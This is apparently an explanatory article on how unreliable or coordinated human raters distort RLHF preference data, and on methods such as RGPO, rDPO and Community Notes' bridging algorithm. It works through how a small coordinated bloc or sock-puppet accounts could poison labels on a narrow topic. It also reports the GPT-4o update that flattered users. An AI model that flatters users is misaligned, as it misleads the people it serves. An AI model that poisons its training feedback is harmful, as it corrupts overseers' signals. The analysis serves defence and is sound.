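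Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the labels used to train AI systems don't express preferences. Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. One rater scored the same ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases where a rater scored the same prompt and reply at least 15 points apart, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. Greetings and other generic exchanges made up 18 of the 25. Since they examined only inconsistent ratings, these figures don't measure how common the problem is.

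Their most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses the PluriHarms data and a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores.

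A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Nobody answered the same question twice. The prompts within a theme also differ, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to dangerous.

This makes the measure hard to interpret. Suppose one rater reads every prompt closely and scores them from 10 to 90 in both the privacy and self-harm themes. Another gives every privacy prompt 20 and every self-harm prompt 80. The first rater's ratio is about 1 and the second's is 0, so the second looks more consistent even though the first may be more careful.

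The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure may combine two separate comparisons. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changed 17 labels, or 11%.

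Even the larger figure wouldn't show that filtering improves labels. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts, where small changes in the panel can reverse the majority verdict. If 52 out of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a randomly chosen half of them will have the opposite majority about a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers removed half the raters at random.

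Chance is unlikely to explain everything, because the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the less consistent raters would therefore make the labels stricter, but without a correct harm score for each prompt, nobody can say whether stricter labels are better. The organiser might be removing careless people, or people who are more tolerant of risky questions.

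The study also gives little reason to attribute inconsistency to particular raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it. In the model for PluriHarms, differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the remaining variation, and differences between themes for about 51%. Someone who is inconsistent on one theme may be consistent on another, so removing them altogether throws away good answers.

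Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model. Their evidence better supports easier changes, such as leaving greetings out of preference data, letting raters say they are unsure, and rewriting questions that people answer differently each time.

### What to do with disagreement that is real

Weighting raters within their groups makes the minority's votes count fully, but the larger group still outweighs the minority by about four to one on contested items. The organiser therefore has to decide what the final label should represent.

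The traditional approach assumes that every item has one true answer and that everything else is noise. This is clearly right for some questions. If a fifth of raters believe that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, the organiser shouldn't preserve their view in the training data. The "Hello" ratings also show that some variation is noise. But on a matter of taste, a more detailed model of errors, such as Dawid–Skene or GLAD, will only describe more precisely how the minority differs from the majority, and will still treat the difference as a mistake.

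Another approach is to train a model on the whole distribution of answers, such as 74% for A and 26% for B. This preserves information that a single label would discard, and lets the organiser postpone the decision. But the distribution mixes opinions with slips. In the running example, the minority is 20% of the raters, but slips raise its answer's share of the votes to 26% on contested items. When all raters hold the same view, slips still produce 10% dissent.

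Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that a distribution doesn't show who disagrees. If 40% of people call a comment abusive, it matters whether the comment targets them. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The organiser chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system draws matching raters and predicts their votes. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of the juries' average scores.

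The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging abusive comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries drawn from the dataset in its original proportions, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These choices changed 14% of the verdicts, but as with filtering, that doesn't prove the verdicts improved. But the moderators chose openly whose judgment should count, whereas filtering determines this as a side effect of measuring reliability.

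The best argument for jury learning is that somebody's judgment always prevails. A majority vote gives the decision to whichever group supplied the most raters, which may depend on where a vendor recruited. Jury learning makes the organiser responsible for choosing whose judgment prevails, but it doesn't determine which jury is fair. It also relies on predictions of how people would vote, which can be wrong, especially for groups with few members in the data.

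Claims that someone can check should have one answer. For matters of taste, an organiser can keep the distribution of answers, and choose a jury when a product has to make one decision for everyone.

### The cost for security

Protecting honest minorities also helps attackers. Suppose one person controls all 20 minority accounts. The attacker answers honestly on 70% of items, gives the opposite of the majority's answer on the other 30%, and adds random slips to each account's answers. Every figure in the minority column of the table stays the same. Nobody can distinguish this attacker from 20 honest people using only the votes.

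Weighting raters within groups raises the attacker's share of the total weight from 7% back to 20%. Juries can give an attacker even more influence. When a jury gives a group 31.5 times its share of the dataset, each account in that group gains influence by the same factor on average. An attacker can get this extra influence by claiming to belong to the group, unless the organiser checks membership.

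Stricter filtering isn't a good answer either. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers. The filters scored raters by their agreement with others or by a model of careless answering. Most spammers' answers looked like those of honest raters, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions instead of spammers.

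Fleisig and colleagues found that removing fewer than 5% of raters was safest. In one dataset with 123 raters, the filters worked best when they removed at most about 4%, or five people. Nineteen of the 123 were spammers, so removing five people would have left at least 14 spammers.

The organiser therefore needs evidence besides the contested votes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend test questions with clear answers and records of how long people spend on each task. These checks and copy detection can catch careless accounts, but a patient attacker can pass them all. Written explanations used to be harder to fake, but an AI assistant can now write 20 different ones in a minute.

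Recruiting raters gives better protection. If the organiser wants a minority's view, it can invite members through organisations that know them, check that each account belongs to a different person, and choose which items they rate. It can then restore the group's full weight while still limiting what the group can change. Uninvited volunteers would keep a lower weight on contested items until the organiser has checked them. Some of them will be honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and they will have less influence than they deserve.

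## Using the weights to train a model

Once the organiser has a weight for each rater, it can train a reward model or run DPO on the weighted labels. Training works like a vote across many similar pairs. A wrong label stays in the data, but the model also trains on thousands of other pairs and learns what they have in common. Mistakes largely cancel out unless they point in the same direction, in which case they add up.

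### Why correlated errors do more damage than random ones

Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If careless raters flip 20% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the model still learns to prefer A. If instead a coordinated bloc has 30% of the weight and always votes for B, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the model learns to prefer B.

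In the table, the reward gap is the difference in scores that makes the first section's formula for P equal the share of votes. The last column shows how much training would multiply the odds of the model writing A instead of B, with β set to 0.1.

| Labels | Votes for A | Reward gap | Odds of A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| 20% flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 | 130 |
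| Bloc with 30% of the weight | 49% | −0.04 | 0.67 |

A model that started out equally likely to write either answer would write A more than 99% of the time in the first two cases. The random flips shrink the reward gap but hardly change the model's behaviour.

A bloc can reverse a preference once its share of the weight exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the share of honest raters who prefer the better answer, whereas random flips can't do so until they reach 50%. The bloc needs 29% of the weight when 70% of honest raters prefer the better answer, and only 9% when 55% do. It needs this share only on the topic it cares about. If 1% of the pairs concern that topic, about 0.3% of all the weight is enough in the 70% case. An organiser who tests the reward model on new labels from honest raters would then see accuracy fall from 70% to 30% on the topic, but by only 0.4 percentage points overall.

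Raters can make errors in the same direction without colluding. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgment shifts under stress, perhaps because they also label disturbing material. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time normally, but only 40% of the time when stressed. If more than two thirds of the labels come from stressed raters, the model learns to prefer B, even if every rater works alone. Independent errors cancel out only if they also average to zero. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data on how often such shifts happen.

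### How many bad labels matter

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how random errors affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half the pairs of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward gap halved at 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with two billion.

Accuracy at picking the preferred answer changed much less. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points, which few organisers would notice. The arithmetic above predicts this, because a smaller gap usually still favours the same answer. On a question where 70% prefer A, randomly flipping 24% of the labels would halve the gap but leave A ahead.

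Which pairs had the wrong labels mattered more. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels by choosing either the clearest pairs or the closest ones. Errors on the clearest pairs left the reward gap largely intact, while errors on the closest pairs nearly eliminated it in both models. Errors on the closest pairs reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 44% when he swapped half of all labels at random.

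He then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with an undamaged one. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, so an organiser watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

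Raters may not catch such errors themselves. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people on Prolific chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. On some questions, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. This suggests that asking people to confirm their labels is a weak check, though it doesn't mean that their original choices were wrong.

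The share of false feedback that is dangerous therefore depends on whether the errors are random or targeted. Random errors may have to reach a sixth to a third of all labels before they halve the reward gap, but an attacker who concentrates on one narrow topic can reverse it with well under 1%.

### Four ways to use the weights

As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, an organiser can combine the votes and then train in the usual way, or train directly on every rater's labels. Direct training often gives better results because it also learns from the items themselves, but it takes more computing. Combining votes first is easier to check because someone can inspect the combined labels before training.

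Suppose the 90% rater from the first section and one 70% rater choose A, while the other three 70% raters choose B. The log-odds weights give A a 62% chance of being right. The organiser has four main options. P is the trained model's probability that a rater prefers A.

| Option | Training loss for this pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weighted winner | −log P | Pushes A's score up as hard as a unanimous vote would |
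| Weight the pair by w | −w × log P | Pushes the same way, but less hard if w is below 1 |
| Keep a soft label | −0.62 × log P − 0.38 × log(1 − P) | Pushes the reward gap towards 0.50 |
| Drop the pair | None | Teaches the model nothing |

Weighting a pair and giving it a soft label train the model toward different targets. If the model trained on this pair alone, a weight of 0.2 would slow its learning, but the score gap would keep widening. The soft label would stop the gap at 0.50, where the model is 62% confident in A. A soft label is therefore better when the organiser wants the model to stay unsure. A weight makes more sense when some labels deserve more influence than others, for example because more people checked them.

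Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's part of the loss by how consistently that rater answers repeated or reworded questions. This avoids penalising people for disagreeing with the majority, but it won't catch an attacker who answers consistently.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which combines several of these options.

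RGPO first converts every vote to "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". It then runs the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each rater a 3×3 error table. If the most probable label for a pair is a tie, RGPO drops the pair. Otherwise it uses that label for training.

Each rater also gets a reliability score q, which is their chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible correct labels. A rater who guesses at random scores about 0.33, and a perfect rater scores 1.

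RGPO next measures how much the raters agree on each remaining pair. It leaves out tie votes and calculates the share of the total reliability behind each answer:

S(A) = sum of q for raters who chose A / sum of q for raters who chose A or B.

S(B) is the rest. The entropy of the two shares,

H = −S(A) × log₂ S(A) − S(B) × log₂ S(B),

is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the shares are equal. The pair's weight is

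w = ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)),

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. Huang and colleagues normally set λ to 1. Finally, RGPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by w.

With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote gets 0.59 and a 2–2 vote gets 0.50. An evenly split pair therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one, unless RGPO drops it as a tie.

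### Results on two datasets

Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on helpfulness judgments from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, with about four votes per pair. The other has 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each of the six positions in its list of judgments as one person. The HelpSteer2 results therefore can't show whether tracking individual people helps.

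They added RGPO to DPO and to two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO doesn't use the starting model as a reference, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. For comparison, they also trained with each method on labels in which every rater had equal weight.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 model. The figures are win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length, without and with RGPO. Before this training, Llama scored 30.3 and Qwen 49.1.

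| Method | Llama, MultiPref | Qwen, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

RGPO improved all 12 of these results, although several gains were tiny. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, it raised Llama's win rate with DPO on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

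The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than before training.

### Where the gains come from

Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using Llama with DPO on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
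|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Pair weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from better labels. Weighting the pairs without the better labels barely changed the score on one test and lowered it on the other.

RGPO's Dawid–Skene step also drops many more pairs as ties, 29% of MultiPref pairs compared with 12% under equal voting. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting labels and how much from removing difficult pairs. Huang and colleagues tried removing votes that raters had marked as uncertain, which helped less than RGPO but affected only 4% of the votes. A better comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with the closest votes.

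Dropping pairs also explains why RGPO's reported training time on MultiPref was 19% shorter than DPO's, since RGPO trained on 19% fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the reduction to less noise and a greater focus on good labels.

The evidence for the exact weighting formula is weak. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 lowers the weight of a unanimous pair only from 0.69 to 0.66, yet the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 36.4% to 39.1%, about as much as RGPO's whole gain over DPO. Such a small change in the weights probably didn't cause the increase, so scores may vary a lot between training runs. The paper lists a single random seed, and repeating the runs with others would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

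### Problems with the design

RGPO uses reliability in two inconsistent ways. When it chooses a label, it combines the votes by multiplying probabilities from the error tables, which gives accurate raters suitably large weights. When it measures agreement, it weights raters in proportion to their scores, so a rater with a score of 0.9 counts only 1.3 times as much as one with 0.7, compared with 2.6 times under the log-odds formula.

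This means the weight can fall even as the label becomes more likely to be right. Suppose a rater with 99% accuracy chooses A and four raters with 60% accuracy choose B. Ignoring ties, A has a 95% chance of being right, so RGPO uses A as the label. But B's raters have 71% of the total reliability, and the pair gets a weight of 0.56 because most raters agree with one another, even though they reject the chosen label. If two of the four switch to A, the chance that A is right rises to 99%, but the weight falls to 0.53. An organiser could avoid this by basing the weight on the label's estimated probability, which the Dawid–Skene step has already calculated.

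Short track records also cause problems. Huang and colleagues found that most raters with very low reliability scores had labelled only a few pairs. It would help to shrink scores toward the average, more strongly for raters with fewer labels.

They also say that the scores don't penalise raters who get difficult pairs. But each rater has one error table for both easy and hard pairs, so a rater given unusually hard pairs can still look unreliable. GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty, would deal with this more directly.

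The most serious problem is that RGPO assumes raters err independently. Huang and colleagues mention that some labels may be adversarial, but their experiments don't include coordinated raters. Dawid–Skene can score two accounts that copy each other as perfect raters, and RGPO would carry this error into training. Its pair weights would make the problem worse: if one person holds all four accounts that vote on a pair, the unanimous result gets a weight of 0.88, while an honest 3–1 vote gets 0.59. An organiser using RGPO should therefore discount copied votes first.

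### What happens when contested pairs disappear

Dropping contested pairs removes some errors, but it also changes what the data covers. In the examples Huang and colleagues describe, raters mostly agree on facts and mathematics and often disagree on creative writing and personal advice. A filter based on agreement will therefore remove more of the writing and advice pairs.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs are about personal advice. If the filter drops 70% of those and 24% of the rest, it removes 29% of the dataset, about the same share as RGPO did. Pairs about advice fall from 10% of the dataset to 4%. The trained model will still give advice, but it will rely more on its earlier training and on what it learned from other subjects. If raters liked long, detailed answers to mathematics questions, the model may also give long, detailed answers to people who are grieving.

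Dropping pairs could also let attackers erase honest feedback about a particular product or political figure. A group too small to win a vote may be able to turn it into a tie, and the filter will then remove the pair.

The organiser can count the dropped pairs by topic and collect more votes on topics that lost too many. Where people disagree about values, the organiser can keep soft labels instead.

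### Correcting for a known error rate

Some methods try to cancel out errors without identifying the raters who made them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed one called robust DPO, or rDPO. It assumes that each label has the same known chance ε of being the wrong way round, independently of the others. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair and L′ is the loss with its label reversed, the corrected loss is

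((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 × L − 0.33 × L′. If a pair's correct label gives the loss L and the reversed label gives L′, the training data contains the correct label 80% of the time and the reversed one 20% of the time. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (1.33L − 0.33L′) + 0.2 × (1.33L′ − 0.33L), which equals L, the loss for the correct label.

Wrong labels still slow learning. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues showed that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with correct labels, where ε is the error rate. This is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

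One experiment compared methods of training a model to write positive film reviews when 40% of the 10,000 training labels had been flipped. A separate classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels averaged 0.88. A more cautious method, which in effect uses soft labels of 60% and 40%, averaged 0.83. On real dialogue data, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. This smaller advantage is probably closer to what an organiser should expect, since the film-review errors matched rDPO's assumptions exactly.

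*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the method as current. It includes the formula and says that most real annotation has an error rate of 5% to 20%. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most corrections assume a uniform error rate, while errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

A uniform correction can't fix correlated errors either. If random flips have reduced support for A from 70% to 62%, correcting for a 20% error rate recovers the original figure: (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70%. If a bloc has reduced support to 49%, the same correction gives 48%, because it treats the majority the bloc created as real and slightly enlarges it.

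An organiser with track records could try correcting the loss with a separate error rate for each rater. The corrected loss is 1.13 × L − 0.13 × L′ for a rater who is right 90% of the time, and 1.75 × L − 0.75 × L′ for one who is right 70% of the time. The less accurate rater's labels get larger multipliers, which keep the loss correct on average but add a lot of noise, so the organiser would still need to give that rater less weight.

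### Training that gives raters no reason to lie

Raters who care about the finished model may exaggerate their preferences to pull it towards what they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether training could remove this incentive. They assume that k raters, each with their own preferences, label a fixed set of pairs. Training is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by answering dishonestly.

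Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater could make the trained model almost worthless to the group by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to no one. The method then favors this false preference over everyone else's real ones.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is at most 1%. The proof uses a classic result that, broadly, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one voter's wishes or choose between two fixed options. One voter's favourite may be terrible for the other 99, and both fixed options may be bad for everybody. Raters with similar tastes could do much better than this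 worst case.

The researchers then looked for a method that almost removes the incentive to lie. The method they found estimates each rater's preferences separately, as numbers measuring how much the rater values each feature of an answer. It takes the median across raters for each feature, then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable preferences that fit the data.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five raters value formality at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a sixth claims to value it at 100. Adding the sixth rater moves the average from 0 to 16.7, but the median only from 0 to 0.5. The most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels halve it.

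These guarantees rely on strong assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and training must be able to adjust every feature independently of the others. The organiser also needs enough labels from each rater to estimate their preferences. One term in the bound on the total loss is proportional to k × √(d/n), so if the number of raters doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep that term the same.

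The results also cover only one rater lying at a time. If one person joins the five honest raters above with five accounts and values formality at 100 on each, the median rises to 51. The median protects against a few exaggerators, but the organiser still has to prevent one person from holding half the accounts.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust the weights during training. Raters state how likely it is that one answer is better, and the organiser later learns which one customers preferred. After each round, it multiplies a rater's weight by

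1 − α × the rater's average squared error,

where α controls how quickly the weights change. For five raters over 100 rounds, their formula sets α to about 0.12. A rater with an average squared error of 0.10 ends up with about six times the weight of one who always says 50%, whose error is 0.25.

Hao and Duan proved that honest answers give raters the most influence over time, and that the average loss compared with following the best rater shrinks to zero. But they assume that raters want as much weight as possible over the whole period. Someone who wants to change one result and then leave has no reason to protect their weight. Hao and Duan tested the method only on simulated raters with random preferences. The method also treats customers' preferences as the truth, which can be dangerous.

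### When honest users share a taste

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, each given a different weight. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

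OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update. Three days after completing the release, it began to restore the earlier version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

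OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause. But other research links flattery to human preferences. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views.

Agreement-based weights would strengthen a taste like this. Suppose 70% of users honestly prefer the more flattering answer. If they get a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.66, as in the previous section's example, the flattering answer's share of the weighted vote rises from 70% to 89%. Identity checks and copy detection don't help either, because the users are real people who answer independently.

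The organiser can instead have trusted reviewers compare flattering and candid answers, score the reward model on those pairs, and refuse to release a model that fails, even if users like it. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good. The organiser could also ask users again a week later whether the advice helped, since people may judge flattery differently once they have acted on it.

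### What laboratories disclose about rater weights

Laboratories have published some details of how they choose raters, but these details reveal little about how much each rater counts. The 2022 InstructGPT paper describes the screening test OpenAI used to choose its contractors. In a paper from the same year, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic said it let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It banned a few for very poor work but didn't filter workers by how often they agreed with others. Anthropic hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

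Both papers describe choosing people, and everyone chosen has the same basic standing. The papers are also four years old and don't show what either company does now. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it weights different sources of feedback, but it gave no figures and didn't say whether some users' ratings count more than others'. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents how much a group of coordinated accounts could change the model.

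## Testing a live system against coordinated raters

An organiser with voting records can measure how much a coordinated group could change the results. It runs a copy of its system on old votes, adds an attacker's accounts and checks which results change. Outsiders can do this too if a platform publishes its data. Researchers have run such tests on Community Notes and Arena (then Chatbot Arena).

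### Replaying old votes with an attack added

The organiser first replays the votes on a copy of the system, without an attacker. If the copy doesn't reproduce the platform's decisions, its results under attack mean little. The organiser then repeats the replay a few times, leaving out some honest votes at random each time, to see how many close decisions change without an attack.

The organiser then picks the target items, some close and some clear-cut, and has trusted people decide the right answers. Both steps should come before the attack, because among thousands of items a few will always look as if an attack had worked.

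The tests should increase the number of simulated accounts and the length of their records. Each account earns its record during the replay by answering like an honest rater, with occasional mistakes, until the attack starts. In some attacks the accounts should lie in all their answers, and in others only on the targets. People who know the code fully but didn't build the defences should design the attacks. Each attack needs many runs. If it fails in all of 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and it would have to fail in all of 100 runs to bring that limit down to 3%.

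Suppose a volunteer site has 1,000 honest raters who are each right 70% of the time and have a weight of 0.85. New accounts start with the same weight. An attacker can raise an account's weight to a cap of 2.20 by paying someone $200 for 20 hours of honest work. The system picks five accounts at random for each yes-or-no item, and the attacker's accounts always vote for the wrong answer on the items the attacker targets. The table shows the share of targeted items that the system gets wrong.

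| Attacker's accounts | No record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 17% | 19% |
| 100 | 26% | 41% |
| 300 | 43% | 68% |

A hundred accounts with long records cost $20,000 and spoil 41% of the targets. Three hundred new accounts do slightly more damage, and they cost nothing if accounts are free. This organiser should therefore stop counting votes from new accounts before making a good record harder to earn.

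The organiser should report how many decisions changed, both as a share of the targeted decisions and as a share of all decisions, because a successful attack on a few items barely changes the overall figure. It should also report what the attack would have cost, including labour.

The organiser also needs to count the honest raters its defences remove. A filter that catches 90 of 100 fake accounts looks much worse if it also removes 60 of the 1,000 honest ones, especially if most of those 60 share a minority view.

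Replaying an old log can't show how people would react to an attack, because the honest raters in it don't become suspicious or leave when the results start to look odd. The log may also contain real attackers, whom the test would count as honest.

### How Community Notes decides what to publish

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write notes that correct or explain posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the model that the algorithm fits to these ratings:

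rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + rater bias × note bias.

Bias is a position on a single scale and can be positive or negative. The algorithm estimates it from the pattern of ratings, not from anything people say about themselves. It fits bias and all the other numbers together by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty on large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on bias, so the algorithm tends to attribute a note's good ratings to a shared viewpoint if one can explain them. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its bias is between −0.5 and 0.5.

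For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.17 and every rater has a leniency of 0.25. If everyone rates a note as helpful, its helpfulness is 1 − 0.17 − 0.25 = 0.58 (ignoring the penalties), so it qualifies. Now suppose the raters form two equal camps with biases of +0.8 and −0.8, and only one camp rates the note as helpful. The average rating is 0.5, so the note's helpfulness is 0.08. Its bias is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so it fails both conditions.

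Researchers call this a bridging algorithm because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. A single camp therefore can't publish a partisan note by recruiting more of its own supporters, as it could under a weighted majority vote, which would publish whatever the larger camp liked.

Blocking a note is easier. The unanimous note in the example is 0.18 above the threshold, so it fails if 19% of its raters switch from helpful to not helpful. If the raters who switch all belong to one camp, just over a third of that camp is enough.

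### How raters gain and lose standing

Community Notes also keeps a track record for each rater. According to the 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the algorithm scores the notes once, then scores them again using only raters who meet certain conditions. They need at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66, where the score is

(s − 10h) / t.

Here t is the number of valid ratings, s is the number that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of notes the rater called helpful that others had overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone with 24 matches out of 30 has a score of 0.80. Calling one abusive note helpful lowers it to 0.47, and a rater who keeps matching at the same rate needs a total of 72 valid ratings to get back above the cut-off. People who write notes must also have a reasonable record as authors.

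A rating is valid only if the rater gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its status. This stops people from building a record by rating old notes whose outcome they can look up, but they can still build one by honestly rating notes whose outcome is obvious. Someone with 100 matches and no mistakes can then get 51 ratings wrong before their share of matches falls below 0.66.

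The rule also has a gap that helps anyone who wants to block notes. A rating becomes valid only if the note ends up as Helpful or Not Helpful. If hostile raters keep a good note stuck at "Needs More Ratings", their votes on it never lower their standing.

### When bad raters become part of the consensus

To measure the algorithm's errors, Truong and colleagues generated ratings for which they knew which notes were helpful and which raters were honest, since nobody knows this for real ratings. They then ran the June 2025 version of the open-source code on them. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, spread among notes and raters much as they are on X.

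In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. Real raters see a small fraction of the notes, and when the data had realistic gaps, the algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished, even though no rater was dishonest and opinion wasn't polarized. The unpublished share exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency.

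The researchers then added bad raters who didn't coordinate. They rated notes honestly if the notes' true helpfulness was below 0.4, and rated better notes as if they were unhelpful. When there were few bad raters, the filter removed most of them. When they made up about 12% of all raters, the filter stopped working and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. If they misbehaved only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to have this effect.

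Truong and colleagues explain that above the threshold, bad raters shift the consensus that the filter judges them against. The simulation's rules show how this can happen. An unbiased rater with a leniency of 0.25 will usually call a note helpful if its true helpfulness is above about 0.08, so both honest and bad raters approve many mediocre notes. Bad raters mark down only the best notes. Once enough of them do so, the best notes no longer pass, but mediocre ones still do. Bad raters approved those mediocre notes, so their records match the outcomes and the filter keeps them.

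This also means the breakdown is less severe than it sounds. All the published notes counted as unhelpful, but so would a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39. The harm to readers comes mainly from good notes not being published.

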